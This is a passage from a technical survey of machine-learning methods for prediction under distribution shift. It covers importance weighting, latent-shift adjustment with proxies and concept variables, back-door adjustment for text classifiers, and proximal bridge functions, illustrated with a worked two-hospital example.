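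In their experiments, L2 regularisation restored some of the importance weights' influence. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not, as expected, because it does not penalise large parameters. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect, but they could not establish why. Vo found that L2 regularisation helped with balanced training data but not with imbalanced data.

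### Losses with a heavier tail

Wang and colleagues dispute that large networks are incompatible with importance weighting. They blame the exponential tail of the usual losses and propose one that falls more slowly. For margins above some value β, it equals

1 / (m − β + 1)^α,

with an ordinary decreasing loss below β. With an exponential tail, a weight adds a constant to an example's margin, and the constant becomes negligible as margins grow. With a tail of 1/m, a weight of 9 in the two-point example *multiplies* the margin by 9^(1/3) ≈ 2.08, relative to the other point's. That ratio persists, and the boundary stays at about −0.35 however long training continues.

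The cube root also explains why their theory calls for weights larger than the ordinary importance weights. Suppose the training data contain τ majority examples for every minority example and the target is balanced, so that the ordinary importance weight is τ. In the high-dimensional setting they analyse, different examples are nearly orthogonal, and each minority example needs about τ times the margin for the two classes to have equal influence. Because of the cube root, this requires a weight of about τ³. With such weights, the target error goes to zero as the problem grows, provided the classes are far enough apart. The maximum-margin classifier's error remains at least 1/8 when the imbalance is severe.

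The experiments tested the loss with α = 1 on two image classification tasks. The first was to distinguish cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats as dogs in the training set. The second was to classify hair colour, which is correlated with sex, in a small sample of the CelebA photographs. Both test sets were balanced. The "raised" weights are the ordinary weights raised to the power 3/2 for the first task and 2 for the second.

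| Test accuracy (%) | Cats/dogs, cross-entropy | Cats/dogs, heavier tail | Hair, cross-entropy | Hair, heavier tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No weights | 60.5 | 56.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
| Ordinary weights | 57.8 | 60.4 | 79.3 | 80.7 |
| Raised weights | 57.4 | 63.0 | 78.7 | 82.7 |
| Ordinary weights, early stopping | 62.5 | 63.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 |
| Raised weights, early stopping | 61.2 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 85.9 |

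In the first three rows, where the networks fit all the training data, weights help with the new, heavier-tailed loss but not with cross-entropy, which supports the diagnosis. The new loss looks less impressive as a practical remedy. On cats and dogs, cross-entropy with early stopping does about as well as the new loss without it, and on hair colour it does better. Discarding data to get a balanced subsample also worked well with cross-entropy. On hair colour, this reached 72% accuracy in the worst of the four groups, compared with 53% for a tuned version of the new loss, although the 72% figure has a standard error of almost nine points.

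Even weights that keep their effect involve a trade-off. In *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error*, Lai and Muthukumar (2024) studied linear classifiers on data with a spurious feature, which agrees with the label in a majority group and contradicts it in a minority group. Their weights set the margin that each group's examples must reach, rather than multiplying the loss, so their effect cannot fade. When the genuine and spurious features are equally strong, each group's error behaves like exp(−C k R²/d), where R measures the strength of the features, d is the number of inputs and C is a constant.

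The weights affect the bounds through k. With 190 majority and 10 minority examples, k is 180.5 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority if both groups have the same margin. Making the margins inversely proportional to group size gives both groups a k of 9.5, which multiplies the minority's exponent by 19 and divides the majority's by the same factor. Upper and lower bounds of this form match up to constants, so the trade-off is not due to a loose proof. An L2 penalty changes only the constants.

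### Estimating the weights during training

The discussion so far has taken the weights as given. Estimating them for images or text is also difficult, because learning the ratio of two distributions over raw pixels is at least as hard as learning the classifier. Good features would make this easier, but they come from a trained classifier, and training that classifier properly requires the weights. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift*, call this a circular dependency. Taking features from a network first trained without weights avoids the dependency, but those features are biased towards the source distribution.

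Dynamic importance weighting updates the weights and the network together. For each small batch of training data, it computes the network's current losses on those examples and on a batch of labelled target examples. Kernel mean matching then weights the training examples so that the two sets of losses resemble each other, and the network takes one training step using those weights. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the training labels randomised, weights from kernel mean matching on the raw data gave 44% accuracy, fixed weights based on a pretrained network's losses gave 76%, and dynamic weights gave 80%.

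Fang and colleagues did not test covariate shift, so these results provide little evidence about it. The method as they ran it also needs some labelled target data (1,000 clean examples in the noise experiments). Label noise may be an unusually favourable case, because giving a mislabelled example a weight near zero is closer to discarding it than to reweighting it.

Their other experiment, on clothing images with some classes 100 times as common as others in training, fits the earlier results better. Accuracy was 83.3% with the true weights, 83.5% without weights and 84.0% with dynamic weights, and these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The dynamic weights were closer to the true ones than the competing methods' weights were, but this is unlikely to explain any gain in accuracy, because the true weights gave none.

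### Larger models without weights

Making a network larger may also reduce the need for importance weights. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) analyses a network with one hidden layer, in which the hidden units' parameters are random and fixed and only the output layer is trained. It derives the network's exact error in the limit where the numbers of input variables, hidden units and training examples grow in proportion. Once there are more hidden units than training examples, adding units never increases the error on either shifted or unshifted inputs. It also never widens the gap between the two errors, and generally narrows it.

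In this regime, the target error is a linear function of the source error as the model grows. The slope is above 1 for shifts that make the task harder, so enlarging the model reduces error more in the target than in the source. Tripuraneni and colleagues point to a similar pattern in image classifiers. One extra percentage point of accuracy on CIFAR-10 tends to come with a gain of about 1.7 points on a newly collected version of the test set.

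The proof covers a favourable case in which the inputs are Gaussian, the labels are a linear function of them plus noise, and there is no regularisation. The simplest version of the result also requires the overall scale of the inputs to stay the same. The gap shrinks but does not necessarily vanish. The result also assumes that p(y | x) is fixed, so it does not apply when a hidden variable changes p(y | x).

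### Weighting in a learned representation

A network's internal features can also make the weights easier to estimate. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026), which computes weights from a summary R(x), learns that summary with a network. The method first trains the representation on labelled source data, then estimates the weights by training a classifier to tell source from target representations, and finally fits a weighted predictor to the representations. The proofs assume that each stage uses separate data.

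Up to logarithmic factors, the part of the error bound that comes from estimating the weights shrinks as m^(−β/(2β + p)), where m is the number of examples used to estimate them, p is the number of inputs and β is the smoothness of the log-ratio. In a representation with d dimensions, d replaces p. For β = 2, halving this term takes 4,096 times as many examples with 20 inputs, but only 8 times as many with a two-dimensional representation of the same smoothness.

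In the experiments, latent-space weighting beat three simpler variants on all six data sets. On Office-Caltech, a collection of object photographs from four sources, accuracy was 37% with weights but no separate representation, 67% with a representation but no weights, and 69% with both. Most of the gain therefore came from the representation. With networks already trained on a large image collection, the method did worse than ordinary unweighted training on eight of ten transfers between sources. Covariate shift is not guaranteed to hold between those sources, so these results test the method's usefulness more than its theory.

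The theory requires the representation to keep everything in x that is relevant to Y. Under covariate shift and overlap, a representation that does this exactly in the source also does it in the target. A learned representation will do it only approximately, and a detail that matters for a few source patients may matter for most target patients. The general error bound therefore includes a term for the average difference between the source and target label probabilities given the representation.

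Suppose the two hospitals had recorded the patient group, so that covariate shift held for the test result and the group together, but the network's representation kept only the test result. Weights computed from the representation would again put the estimated disease rate among positive tests at 0.68 instead of the correct 0.22. Weights computed from the full records would give 0.22, even for a predictor that uses only the test result.

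## Recovering a hidden group and adjusting for it

Computing importance weights from the full patient records requires both hospitals to record the group, but sometimes only the source hospital does. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the example of sensitive demographic categories, which researchers may collect for training but can't access once the predictor is in use. We can then learn from the source data how the label depends on the inputs within each group, but we don't know how common each group is in the target.

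### The adjustment formula

Under latent shift, the target averages the same within-group relations as the source, but with its own group shares:

q(y | x) = Σ_u p(y | x, u) q(u | x).

The source data provide p(y | x, u). For the shares, Bayes' rule gives q(u | x) = q(x | u) q(u) / q(x), and latent shift allows p(x | u) to replace q(x | u). A second use of Bayes' rule, this time in the source, turns p(x | u) into p(u | x) p(x) / p(u). The result is

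q(y | x) = [ p(x) / q(x) ] Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u | x) q(u) / p(u).

The factor in front is the same for every label y, so it only rescales the probabilities. Leaving it out gives the adjustment formula,

q(y | x) ∝ Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u | x) q(u) / p(u),

where ∝ means that the two sides agree once the right-hand side is rescaled to add up to one over the labels. Without the last factor, the sum would be the source predictor p(y | x). The ratio q(u) / p(u) makes each group count more or less according to how its share has changed, and q(u) is the only part that the source data cannot supply.

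### Estimating the group shares

Unlabelled target inputs are enough to find q(u), because they are a mixture of the groups' inputs:

q(x) = Σ_u p(x | u) q(u).

In the hospital example, let q be the unknown share of group 1 at the target hospital. Group 1 tests positive 80% of the time and group 0 tests positive 20% of the time, so the overall share of positive tests is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. The target hospital reports 74%, and solving 0.2 + 0.6q = 0.74 gives q = 0.9. The ratios q(u) / p(u) are therefore 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 for group 1 and 0.1 / 0.9 ≈ 0.111 for group 0. Group 1 makes up 30.8% of the source patients who test positive, so the adjustment formula gives

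disease: 0.2 × 0.308 × 9 + 0.9 × 0.692 × 0.111 ≈ 0.62

no disease: 0.8 × 0.308 × 9 + 0.1 × 0.692 × 0.111 ≈ 2.2

and 0.62 / (0.62 + 2.2) ≈ 0.22. The prediction moves from 0.68 to the correct rate, without a single diagnosis or group record from the target hospital.

With more groups, the same idea leads to a linear system. Dividing the mixture equation by p(x) gives

q(x) / p(x) = Σ_u p(u | x) q(u) / p(u),

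which is one equation for each value of x, with one unknown ratio for each group. If x is an image or a long medical record, there are far too many values to list. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore borrow a technique that Lipton, Wang and Smola developed for label shift. They replace x with the output f(x) of a classifier and use the frequency of each output in the source and the target. The classifier may make many mistakes. Under latent shift its error rates within each group are the same in both environments, so the system takes them into account.

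The system has a unique solution only if the groups differ enough in their inputs. A yes/no test can determine the shares of two groups but not three, because the positive rate and the requirement that the shares add up to one give only two equations. Even when the solution is unique, small differences between groups make the estimate imprecise. With 1,000 target patients, the standard error of the 74% figure is about 1.4 points, and dividing by the slope of 0.6 gives a standard error of 2.3 points for q. If the groups' positive rates were 0.55 and 0.45, the slope would be 0.1 and the standard error of q would be about 16 points.

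The solution also allows a limited check of the latent-shift assumption. Any mixture of the two groups has a positive rate between 0.2 and 0.8, so a target hospital with 90% positive tests would contradict the assumption. Any rate within that range fits some value of q, even if the assumption is false.

Moving to a third hospital requires no retraining. One estimates q(x) there, solves for the new ratios and puts them into the formula.

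### Adjustment in text classifiers

Landeiro and Culotta, in *Robust Text Classification in the Presence of Confounding Bias*, had used a similar sum for text classifiers in 2016. They too assumed that the training data include the confounder and the data in deployment do not. Their predictor is

Σ_u p(y | x, u) p(u),

which researchers in causal inference call back-door adjustment. There it gives the probability of y after an intervention that sets X to x. Landeiro and Culotta wanted robust predictions and did not interpret the result causally.

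The weights p(u) are the overall group shares in the source. They do not depend on x, and the calculation uses no information about the target. Under latent shift, this adjustment can make a prediction worse. For a positive test in the hospital example, the sum is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.83, which is further from the correct 0.22 than the unadjusted 0.68. Even using the target's group shares would give 0.27, because the weights still would not depend on the test result.

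But the method addresses another kind of shift, in which the group shares stay the same but the relation between group and label, p(y | u), changes. *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2018) illustrates this with a classifier that predicts from people's tweets whether they smoke. If 90% of the women and 50% of the men in the training data smoke, the classifier learns to treat words typical of women as signs of smoking. If only 10% of the women among new users smoke, those words are misleading.

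The adjustment works largely by changing the fitted coefficients. Landeiro and Culotta fit a logistic regression to the words in a text plus an indicator for the group. The indicator accounts for much of the association between group and label, so words that merely reveal the group get smaller coefficients. Giving the indicator a value of 10 instead of 1 strengthens this effect, because L2 regularisation then constrains the indicator less. In one experiment, the classifier predicted whether a Twitter user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. The coefficients for words such as "makeup" and "leggings" shrank almost to zero, while "brooklyn" and "dodgers" remained important.

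They varied the relation between gender and city in the training and test data by choosing which users to include. When this relation changed most between training and test, the adjusted classifier was about 20 points more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. When it didn't change, the adjusted classifier was about 2 points less accurate. One of their baselines predicted label and gender jointly and then summed over gender. It did worst overall, which is unsurprising because the sum is just p(y | x) again and makes no correction.

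Naturally occurring shifts were smaller, but adjustment still helped. Landeiro and Culotta predicted the party of members of the US Congress from their tweets, with the topic (healthcare or not) as the confounder. The F1 score of ordinary logistic regression, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.785 without a shift to 0.64 at the largest shift, where the adjusted classifier scored about 8 points higher. In Canada, where a change of government reversed which party was in power, discarding data to balance the groups outperformed every other method, including adjustment, until the training set included 58 speakers from the new parliament.

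Errors in the group labels are a more serious weakness. On the Twitter data, adjustment raised the F1 score from 0.78 to 0.82 when the recorded genders were correct, but the gain shrank as Landeiro and Culotta replaced more of them with wrong ones. This matters because text data sets seldom record gender or age, so researchers have to predict them. *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) proposes estimating how the confounder relates to the label, then revising the predicted confounders to match that relation.

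Adjusting for the wrong variable can also reduce accuracy. In restaurant and business reviews, adjusting for the reviewer's gender reduced it slightly, apparently because men and women wrote similar things. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) applies the method to clinical notes from two institutions, with the institution as the confounder. This avoids the labelling problem because each note's source is already known.

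### A group missing from the source

The adjustment formula divides by p(u), so every group in the target must also occur in the source. Ying, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation*, analyse a case where one group is missing from the source. Their groups are combinations of the label Y and a recorded attribute A. In photographs of birds, for example, Y is the type of bird (waterbird or landbird) and A is the background (water or land). The source has no waterbirds on water, while the target has all four combinations. A group can also be missing in medical data when a study's inclusion criteria exclude certain patients.

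On land backgrounds, both types of bird occur in the source, and an ordinary label-shift correction works. On water, a classifier trained on the source would always answer "landbird". But the target's water photographs are a mixture of landbirds, whose appearance the source shows, and waterbirds. Let λ be the landbirds' share of this mixture. Whatever the landbirds cannot account for must be waterbirds, so in the target

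P(waterbird | x, water) = 1 − λ p(x | water) / q(x | water).

Suppose λ = 0.6 and photographs like x are three times as common among the target's water photographs as among the source's. The probability that x shows a waterbird is then 1 − 0.6 / 3 = 0.8. A classifier that separates source from target photographs can estimate this ratio of three, as in importance weighting.

λ is harder to recover. The target's photographs are also consistent with a smaller λ, because some of the birds that look like landbirds could be waterbirds of similar appearance. Ruling this out requires what Ying and colleagues call an anchor set, a kind of photograph that landbirds on water sometimes produce and waterbirds on water never do. If such photographs are 60% as common among the target's water photographs as among the source's, λ must be 0.6. Their formal identification result instead assumes that the missing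 group's share of the target is known. The source data can provide neither an anchor set nor this share.

The method also assumes that p(x | y, a) is the same in both environments and that the target data include A. Ying and colleagues consider the first assumption reasonable for medical images, because a disease should look the same at two hospitals in patients of the same age or sex. It would fail if the hospitals used scanners that produce noticeably different images. The theory also doesn't cover backgrounds that appear only in the target environment, such as sky.

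Ying and colleagues tested the method on 11,788 bird photographs, using features from pretrained image networks. In most settings it beat both the unadapted source classifier and a label-shift correction that ignored the background. Its advantage was clearest when the source contained 70% of the landbirds on water, the only source group with water backgrounds. When either of the two groups on land was very rare in the source or the target, the method could do worse than both alternatives. The theory allows only one group to be missing, and a very rare group is almost missing too.

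### When nobody recorded the group

If the source hospital did not record the group either, p(y | x, u), p(u | x) and p(u) are all unknown. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recover them using two extra variables in the source data: a proxy W, such as the region where a patient lives, and a concept variable C, which summarises the information in the inputs about the label. In their medical example, X consists of raw measurements such as temperature and blood cultures, Y is a disease, and C is a physician's summary of the presence and spread of an infection.

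In the causal graph, U influences all four recorded variables, and X affects Y only through C (X → C → Y). Nothing except U influences W, and W influences nothing. The theorem for discrete variables rests on four assumptions:

- A1: The data follow this graph, and every independence between variables is one that the graph implies. The source data contain X, C, Y and W, and the target data contain only X.
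- A2: The shift is a latent shift.
- A3: U has a finite number of groups, and X and W each have at least that many possible values.
- A4: Every group in the target also occurs in the source, the linear systems have enough independent equations, and p(y | c, u) differs between the groups.

Under these assumptions, q(y | x) is identified. The proof adapts a result of Kuroki and Pearl about causal effects. Among patients with the same summary c, the variables X, Y and W are unrelated within each group, so any association between them comes from the mixture of groups:

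p(y, x, w | c) = Σ_u p(y | c, u) p(x | c, u) p(w | u) p(u | c).

X, Y and W act as three separate noisy measurements of the same hidden group. Two would not be enough, because many different mixtures can produce the same joint distribution of two variables. C makes X and Y separate measurements, since otherwise X would influence Y within each group.

### The algorithm step by step

In the hospital example, suppose the proxy W is 1 for 70% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Suppose also that the source patients with one particular summary c are split evenly between the two groups. Among these patients, the disease rate is 0.3 in group 1 and 0.8 in group 0, and the rate of positive tests is 0.9 in group 1 and 0.4 in group 0. The hospital knows none of these figures, only pooled rates such as the 65% rate of positive tests among patients with summary c.

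1. Form two matrices from the pooled rates. The entries of A are 1, P(W=1), P(X=1) and P(X=1, W=1), all among patients with summary c. The entries of B are the same quantities restricted to patients who also have the disease, P(Y=1), P(Y=1, W=1) and so on. With a semicolon between rows, A = [1, 0.45; 0.65, 0.355] and B = [0.55, 0.185; 0.295, 0.1265].

2. Compute A⁻¹B and decompose it. Each group contributes the same to B as to A, except that its disease rate multiplies the contribution. Multiplying by A⁻¹ therefore cancels everything except the disease rates and the proxy rates. Here A⁻¹B = [1, 0.14; −1, 0.10], whose eigenvalues are 0.3 and 0.8, the disease rates of the two groups. The corresponding left eigenvectors, scaled to start with 1, are (1, 0.7) and (1, 0.2). Their second entries are the proxy rates p(W=1 | u).

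3. Find the group shares p(u | x) from the proxy. Among all source patients who test positive, 35.4% have W = 1. If s is the share of group 1 among them, then 0.2 + 0.5s = 0.354, so s = 0.308.

4. Solve for q(u) / p(u) with the target's unlabelled inputs, as before. The ratios are 9 and 0.111.

5. Find the disease rates p(y | x, u). Among positive tests, 47% of patients with W = 1 have the disease, compared with 80% of those with W = 0. By Bayes' rule, group 1 makes up 61% of the first set and 14% of the second. If a and b are the disease rates in groups 1 and 0, then 0.61a + 0.39b = 0.47 and 0.14a + 0.86b = 0.80. The solution is a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, up to rounding.

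6. Put everything into the adjustment formula, which again gives 0.22.

The second step does not show which eigenvalue belongs to which group, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues number the groups in order of their eigenvalues. Any numbering gives the same result if it stays the same through all the steps, because the adjustment formula sums over all the groups. The numbering would matter to someone who wanted to know which group was the poorer one.

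The analyst chooses the number of groups in this procedure rather than estimating it from the data. If the proxy W has more values than there are groups, the analyst merges some of its categories. Two groups are a natural choice for a binary proxy, but the algorithm will then return two even if there are really three.

The second step is also sensitive to noise, because it inverts A. With two groups, the determinant of A is the product of the two group shares, the difference in test rates and the difference in proxy rates, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. If the proxy rates differed by only 0.05 instead of 0.5, the determinant would be ten times smaller, and inverting A would amplify sampling errors about ten times as much.

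### An autoencoder for high-dimensional data

Tables of probabilities become impractical when X has many dimensions. For continuous X and W, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove a similar theorem with functions in place of the matrices, but applying it requires estimating whole probability densities. They instead train a neural network to model the hidden group. This is justified because any joint distribution that satisfies the assumptions and matches the observed data gives the same q(y | x).

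The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. An encoder takes X, C, Y and W and outputs probabilities for discrete categories, which represent the groups. Four separate decoders reconstruct the variables using only inputs consistent with the causal graph: X and W from the category alone, C from the category and X, and Y from the category and C. Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a penalty that keeps the overall distribution of categories close to uniform. Sampling a discrete category would normally block gradient-based training, so the network uses a smooth approximation (the Gumbel-softmax distribution).

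After training, the encoder assigns a category to every source record, and the problem is then the same as with a recorded group. Ordinary classifiers estimate p(u | x) and p(y | x, u), unlabelled target inputs give q(u) / p(u), and the adjustment formula combines these estimates into a prediction for the target environment.

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found the network hard to tune. It worked better with more categories, and they used ten in an experiment with two true groups and a binary proxy. Their theorems do not cover ten categories with a binary proxy, so the good results in that experiment do not follow directly from the theory.

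### The simulation

The experiments used simulated data sets of 10,000 records with two groups, two continuous inputs, three binary concepts, a binary proxy and a binary label. Group 1 made up 10% of the source, and its share of the target ranged from 10% to 90%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues chose the parameters so that the source predictor would fail. The relation between X and Y differed strongly across the groups, and X did not fully reveal the group.

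The first test of the matrix algorithm sorted the inputs into two clusters. Group 1's share rose from 10% in the source data to 90% in the target data, and the proxy was at its noisiest, matching the true group about 84% of the time. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the estimated q(y | x) was 0.194 for the source predictor, 0.056 for the algorithm, and 0.004 for an estimate from labelled target data.

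Another experiment used continuous inputs with the same shift and proxy. It compared methods by AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Method | Source AUROC | Target AUROC | Target accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source predictor, unadapted | 0.956 | 0.686 | 79.7 |
| Covariate-shift weighting | 0.911 | 0.327 | 92.0 |
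| Label-shift weighting, true weights | 0.956 | 0.685 | 82.9 |
| Autoencoder without the graph structure | 0.955 | 0.673 | 79.4 |
| Autoencoder with the graph structure | 0.943 | 0.813 | 89.2 |
| Adjustment formula, group recorded in the source | 0.784 | 0.917 | 93.2 |
| Trained on labelled target data | 0.761 | 0.919 | 93.4 |

When the source data include the group, the adjustment formula does almost as well as training on target labels. When they do not, the structured autoencoder closes a little over half of the gap between the unadapted predictor and the one trained on the target. The unstructured autoencoder is trained on the same variables but does no better than the unadapted predictor. This suggests that the hidden group can be recovered because of the independences in the graph, and that adding C and W to a flexible model is not enough.

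Covariate-shift weighting ranked cases worse than chance on average, though its AUROC varied widely between runs (the standard deviation was 0.135). Its accuracy, 92.0%, was still higher than the structured autoencoder's. This can happen when one label is much more common than the other, because a predictor that nearly always gives the common label is usually right. As with AUROC, the structured autoencoder did better on cross-entropy, which scores the predicted probabilities (0.25 against 0.42 for covariate-shift weighting, where lower is better).

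The proxy's quality mattered most for the continuous version of the eigendecomposition. When the proxy matched the group at least about 98% of the time, both this method and the structured autoencoder reduced the damage from the shift. At 84%, the eigendecomposition did worse than the unadapted source predictor, even though Alabdulmohsin and colleagues had centred its density estimates on the true group means, which would be unknown in practice. It performed about the same without the adaptation step, so the problem probably lay in the density estimates or the decomposition. The matrix algorithm had worked with equally noisy proxies, but on a much simpler problem with only two input clusters.

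### Assumptions about the graph

All of these simulations satisfy the assumptions by construction. With real data, the method relies mainly on two independence assumptions. Within each group, the proxy must be independent of everything else, and the inputs must be independent of the label once the concepts are known. Because both assumptions are conditional on U, they cannot be tested directly without observing it. When C has several values, they can be checked indirectly. The proxy rates p(w | u) should not depend on c, so the algorithm should find the same rates for each value of c. Disagreement beyond sampling error would show that some assumption is wrong, but agreement would not show that all of them hold.

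The second independence is a strong assumption. It fails if the graph has a direct edge from X to Y, for instance because a patient's temperature predicts the disease in a way that the physician's summary does not capture. X and Y are then not separate measurements of the group, and the eigendecomposition no longer isolates the groups' disease rates. In the hospital example, leaving out C and using only the test result as the input would create this problem. An edge between W and any other recorded variable similarly breaks the first independence, as when the region where patients live affects which tests they receive.

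Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prove that their own approach needs these conditions, but not that the conditions are necessary in general. Removing C or W does not work unless something else is known about the group, such as its relation to the proxy. They suggest that researchers could collect concepts and proxies deliberately, which seems more realistic than finding suitable ones in existing records.

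Recovering the group may also be unnecessary. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (2024) points out that a model of the hidden variable can use much of its capacity on variation unrelated to the shift, and it uses bridge functions to adapt without recovering the variable.

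## Bridge functions: averaging over a hidden variable without recovering it

The adjustment formula ends in an average over the groups, so a method that computes this average directly does not need to recover the groups. Bridge functions do this with a proxy. They come from proximal causal inference, which estimates treatment effects when a confounder is unobserved but proxies for it are available. *Doubly Robust Proxy Causal Learning with Neural Mean Embeddings* (2026) describes the approach as working "without observing or estimating U". *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation*, by Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, applies the approach to prediction in a new environment.

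### The bridge equation

A bridge function h(w, x) gives each value w of the proxy a number such that, within every group u,

Σ_w h(w, x) p(w | u) = E[Y | x, u].

The right-hand side is the group's average label, which for a yes/no label is the probability of a yes. If W is independent of X within each group, averaging both sides over the target's groups gives

Σ_w h(w, x) q(w | x) = E_q[Y | x].

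U has dropped out. Someone who knows h needs only unlabelled target records of X and W to make the prediction.

For the two hospitals, take a proxy that is 1 for 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 0 (slightly different from the one in the eigendecomposition example). After a positive test the disease rates are 0.2 and 0.9, so the bridge must satisfy

0.8 h(1) + 0.2 h(0) = 0.2

0.3 h(1) + 0.7 h(0) = 0.9.

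The solution is h(1) = −0.08 and h(0) = 1.32. Neither number is a probability, and only their averages mean anything. At the target hospital, 78.6% of patients who test positive have W = 1, and the average is

0.786 × (−0.08) + 0.214 × 1.32 ≈ 0.22,

the correct disease rate. At the source hospital, where 45.4% have W = 1, the same h gives 0.68, which is also correct.

Adding W to the inputs of an ordinary predictor does not work. At the source hospital, the disease rate among positive tests is 0.52 for patients with W = 1 and 0.82 for those with W = 0. Averaging these rates over the target's proxies gives 0.58. A patient with W = 1 is much more likely to belong to group 1 at the target hospital than at the source, so p(y | x, w) changes with the mix of groups, while h does not.

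### Finding the bridge from observed data

The calculation above used rates within the groups, which nobody has recorded. One source hospital alone supplies a single equation for positive tests:

0.454 h(1) + 0.546 h(0) = 0.68.

The bridge (−0.08, 1.32) satisfies it, but so do the ordinary disease rates (0.52, 0.82) and infinitely many other pairs. A source hospital with a different mix of groups supplies another equation. If half its patients belong to group 1, then 70% of its positive tests have W = 1 and 34% have the disease, so

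0.70 h(1) + 0.30 h(0) = 0.34.

Together the two equations have only one solution, −0.08 and 1.32. In effect, the two hospitals determine a straight line,

disease rate = 1.32 − 1.4 × share with W = 1,

and the target's share of 78.6% shows where on that line to read off the prediction. The target lies outside the range of the two sources, so this is extrapolation. What justifies it is the assumption of latent shift with two groups, which puts every hospital on the same line.

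With more groups the line becomes a system of equations. For each x, Tsai and colleagues collect the source domains' label probabilities in one matrix and their proxy probabilities in another, with one column per domain. The bridge is then

M(x) = P(Y | x, sources) P(W | x, sources)⁺,

where ⁺ denotes the generalised inverse. This requires at least as many proxy values and at least as many source domains as there are hidden groups. The domains' mixes of groups must also be linearly independent, so ten hospitals with the same mix count as one.

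The same bridge can answer a causal question. In *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025) average it over the target's overall proxy distribution q(w) instead of q(w | x). In the hospital example, 75% of all target patients have W = 1, so the result is 1.32 − 1.4 × 0.75 = 0.27, the same as back-door adjustment gives with the target's group shares.

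### Using a concept variable instead of several sources

A single source hospital can be enough if it records a concept variable C through which X affects Y. The bridge is then h(w, c), and patients with the same c but different x take the place of different hospitals. In the earlier example, half of the source patients with one particular summary c are in each group. Of those who test positive, 65% have W = 1 under the new proxy and 45% have the disease. Of those who test negative, 37% have W = 1 and 73% have the disease. The line through these two points gives h(1, c) = 0.1 and h(0, c) = 1.1.

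The target prediction averages over both recorded variables:

E_q[Y | x] = Σ_{w,c} h(w, c) q(w, c | x).

The method therefore needs unlabelled target records of X, W and C, while Alabdulmohsin and colleagues' method needs only X. In return, U can be continuous, and the analyst need not know the number of groups. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

### Completeness and positivity

The bridge equation may have no solution. For example, if W is 1 for half the patients in both groups, ½h(1) + ½h(0) would have to equal both 0.2 and 0.9. With continuous variables, averaging over a noisy proxy smooths out detail, so if the label depends on U in too fine-grained a way, no well-behaved h can reproduce the dependence. Existence proofs therefore include a condition on how quickly the detail in that dependence shrinks at finer scales.

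A function can also fit the source data without being a bridge. Let g(u) be its error in group u, meaning the difference between the group's average label and the average of h over the group's proxies. The source data show only that these errors average to zero at each observed x and c. Errors of +0.1 and −0.1 would go unnoticed in a population with equal groups and would bias the prediction in any other. Completeness is the assumption that rules this out. In the concept setting it states that

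E[g(U) | x, c] = 0 for all x and c only if g(U) = 0,

for every g with a finite mean square. For finitely many groups this is a rank condition, which holds if the mix of groups varies enough with x. With several source domains, the variation has to come from the domains.

Tsai and colleagues also assume positivity, which is overlap applied to U. Under these conditions, if the source equation has a solution, the prediction is identified even if h is not. When the proxy has more values than there are groups, many bridge functions solve the equation, but they all have the same average in the target.

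Several source domains cannot guarantee completeness when U is continuous. The counterexample in *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* lets U range from −π to π and gives source domain r the density

p(u | x, r) = (1 + cos(ru)) / 2π.

Suppose that with k source domains a candidate bridge has the error g(u) = cos((k + 1)u). The product of two cosines with different frequencies averages to zero, so the candidate fits all k domains perfectly. In domain k + 1 its prediction is off by ½. Adding that domain to the training data reveals this error, but an error of cos((k + 2)u) would still go undetected. If the error function is smooth, more domains should make the prediction more accurate, though Tsai and colleagues leave the rate of improvement to future work.

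In one simulation, two source domains were enough even though U was continuous. The setting was easy, however, because the label was (2U − 1)X and the proxy's average was 2U − 1, which makes the simple function h(w, x) = wx an exact bridge.

### Weak proxies and incomplete ones

Now suppose that W is 1 for 55% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. The bridge still exists, but its values become h(1) = −6.1 and h(0) = 7.9. With exact probabilities, the target prediction is still 0.22. But an error of one percentage point in the share of patients with W = 1 now moves the prediction by 14 points, compared with 1.4 for the stronger proxy. With 1,000 positive tests at the target hospital, the prediction has a standard error of about 22 points, up from 1.8. These figures assume that h is known exactly, and estimating it adds error.

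Source hospitals that are too similar cause the same problem. If group 1 made up 12% of the other source hospital's patients instead of 50%, the share with W = 1 among positive tests would be 47.6%, compared with 45.4% at the original one. With 1,000 positive tests from each hospital, this difference is about as large as its standard error, so the estimated slope of the line would be very imprecise.

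Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies*, measure a proxy's strength by κ, the smallest singular value of the matrix that the estimator has to invert. The sampling part of their error bound for the bridge is proportional to

√(d / n) / √(κ² + λ),

where d is the number of basis functions, n the sample size and λ a ridge penalty. Without the penalty, and with everything else fixed, a tenfold drop in κ takes 100 times as much data to offset. The penalty stabilises the estimate but adds a bias proportional to λ / (κ² + λ), which is itself largest when κ is small.

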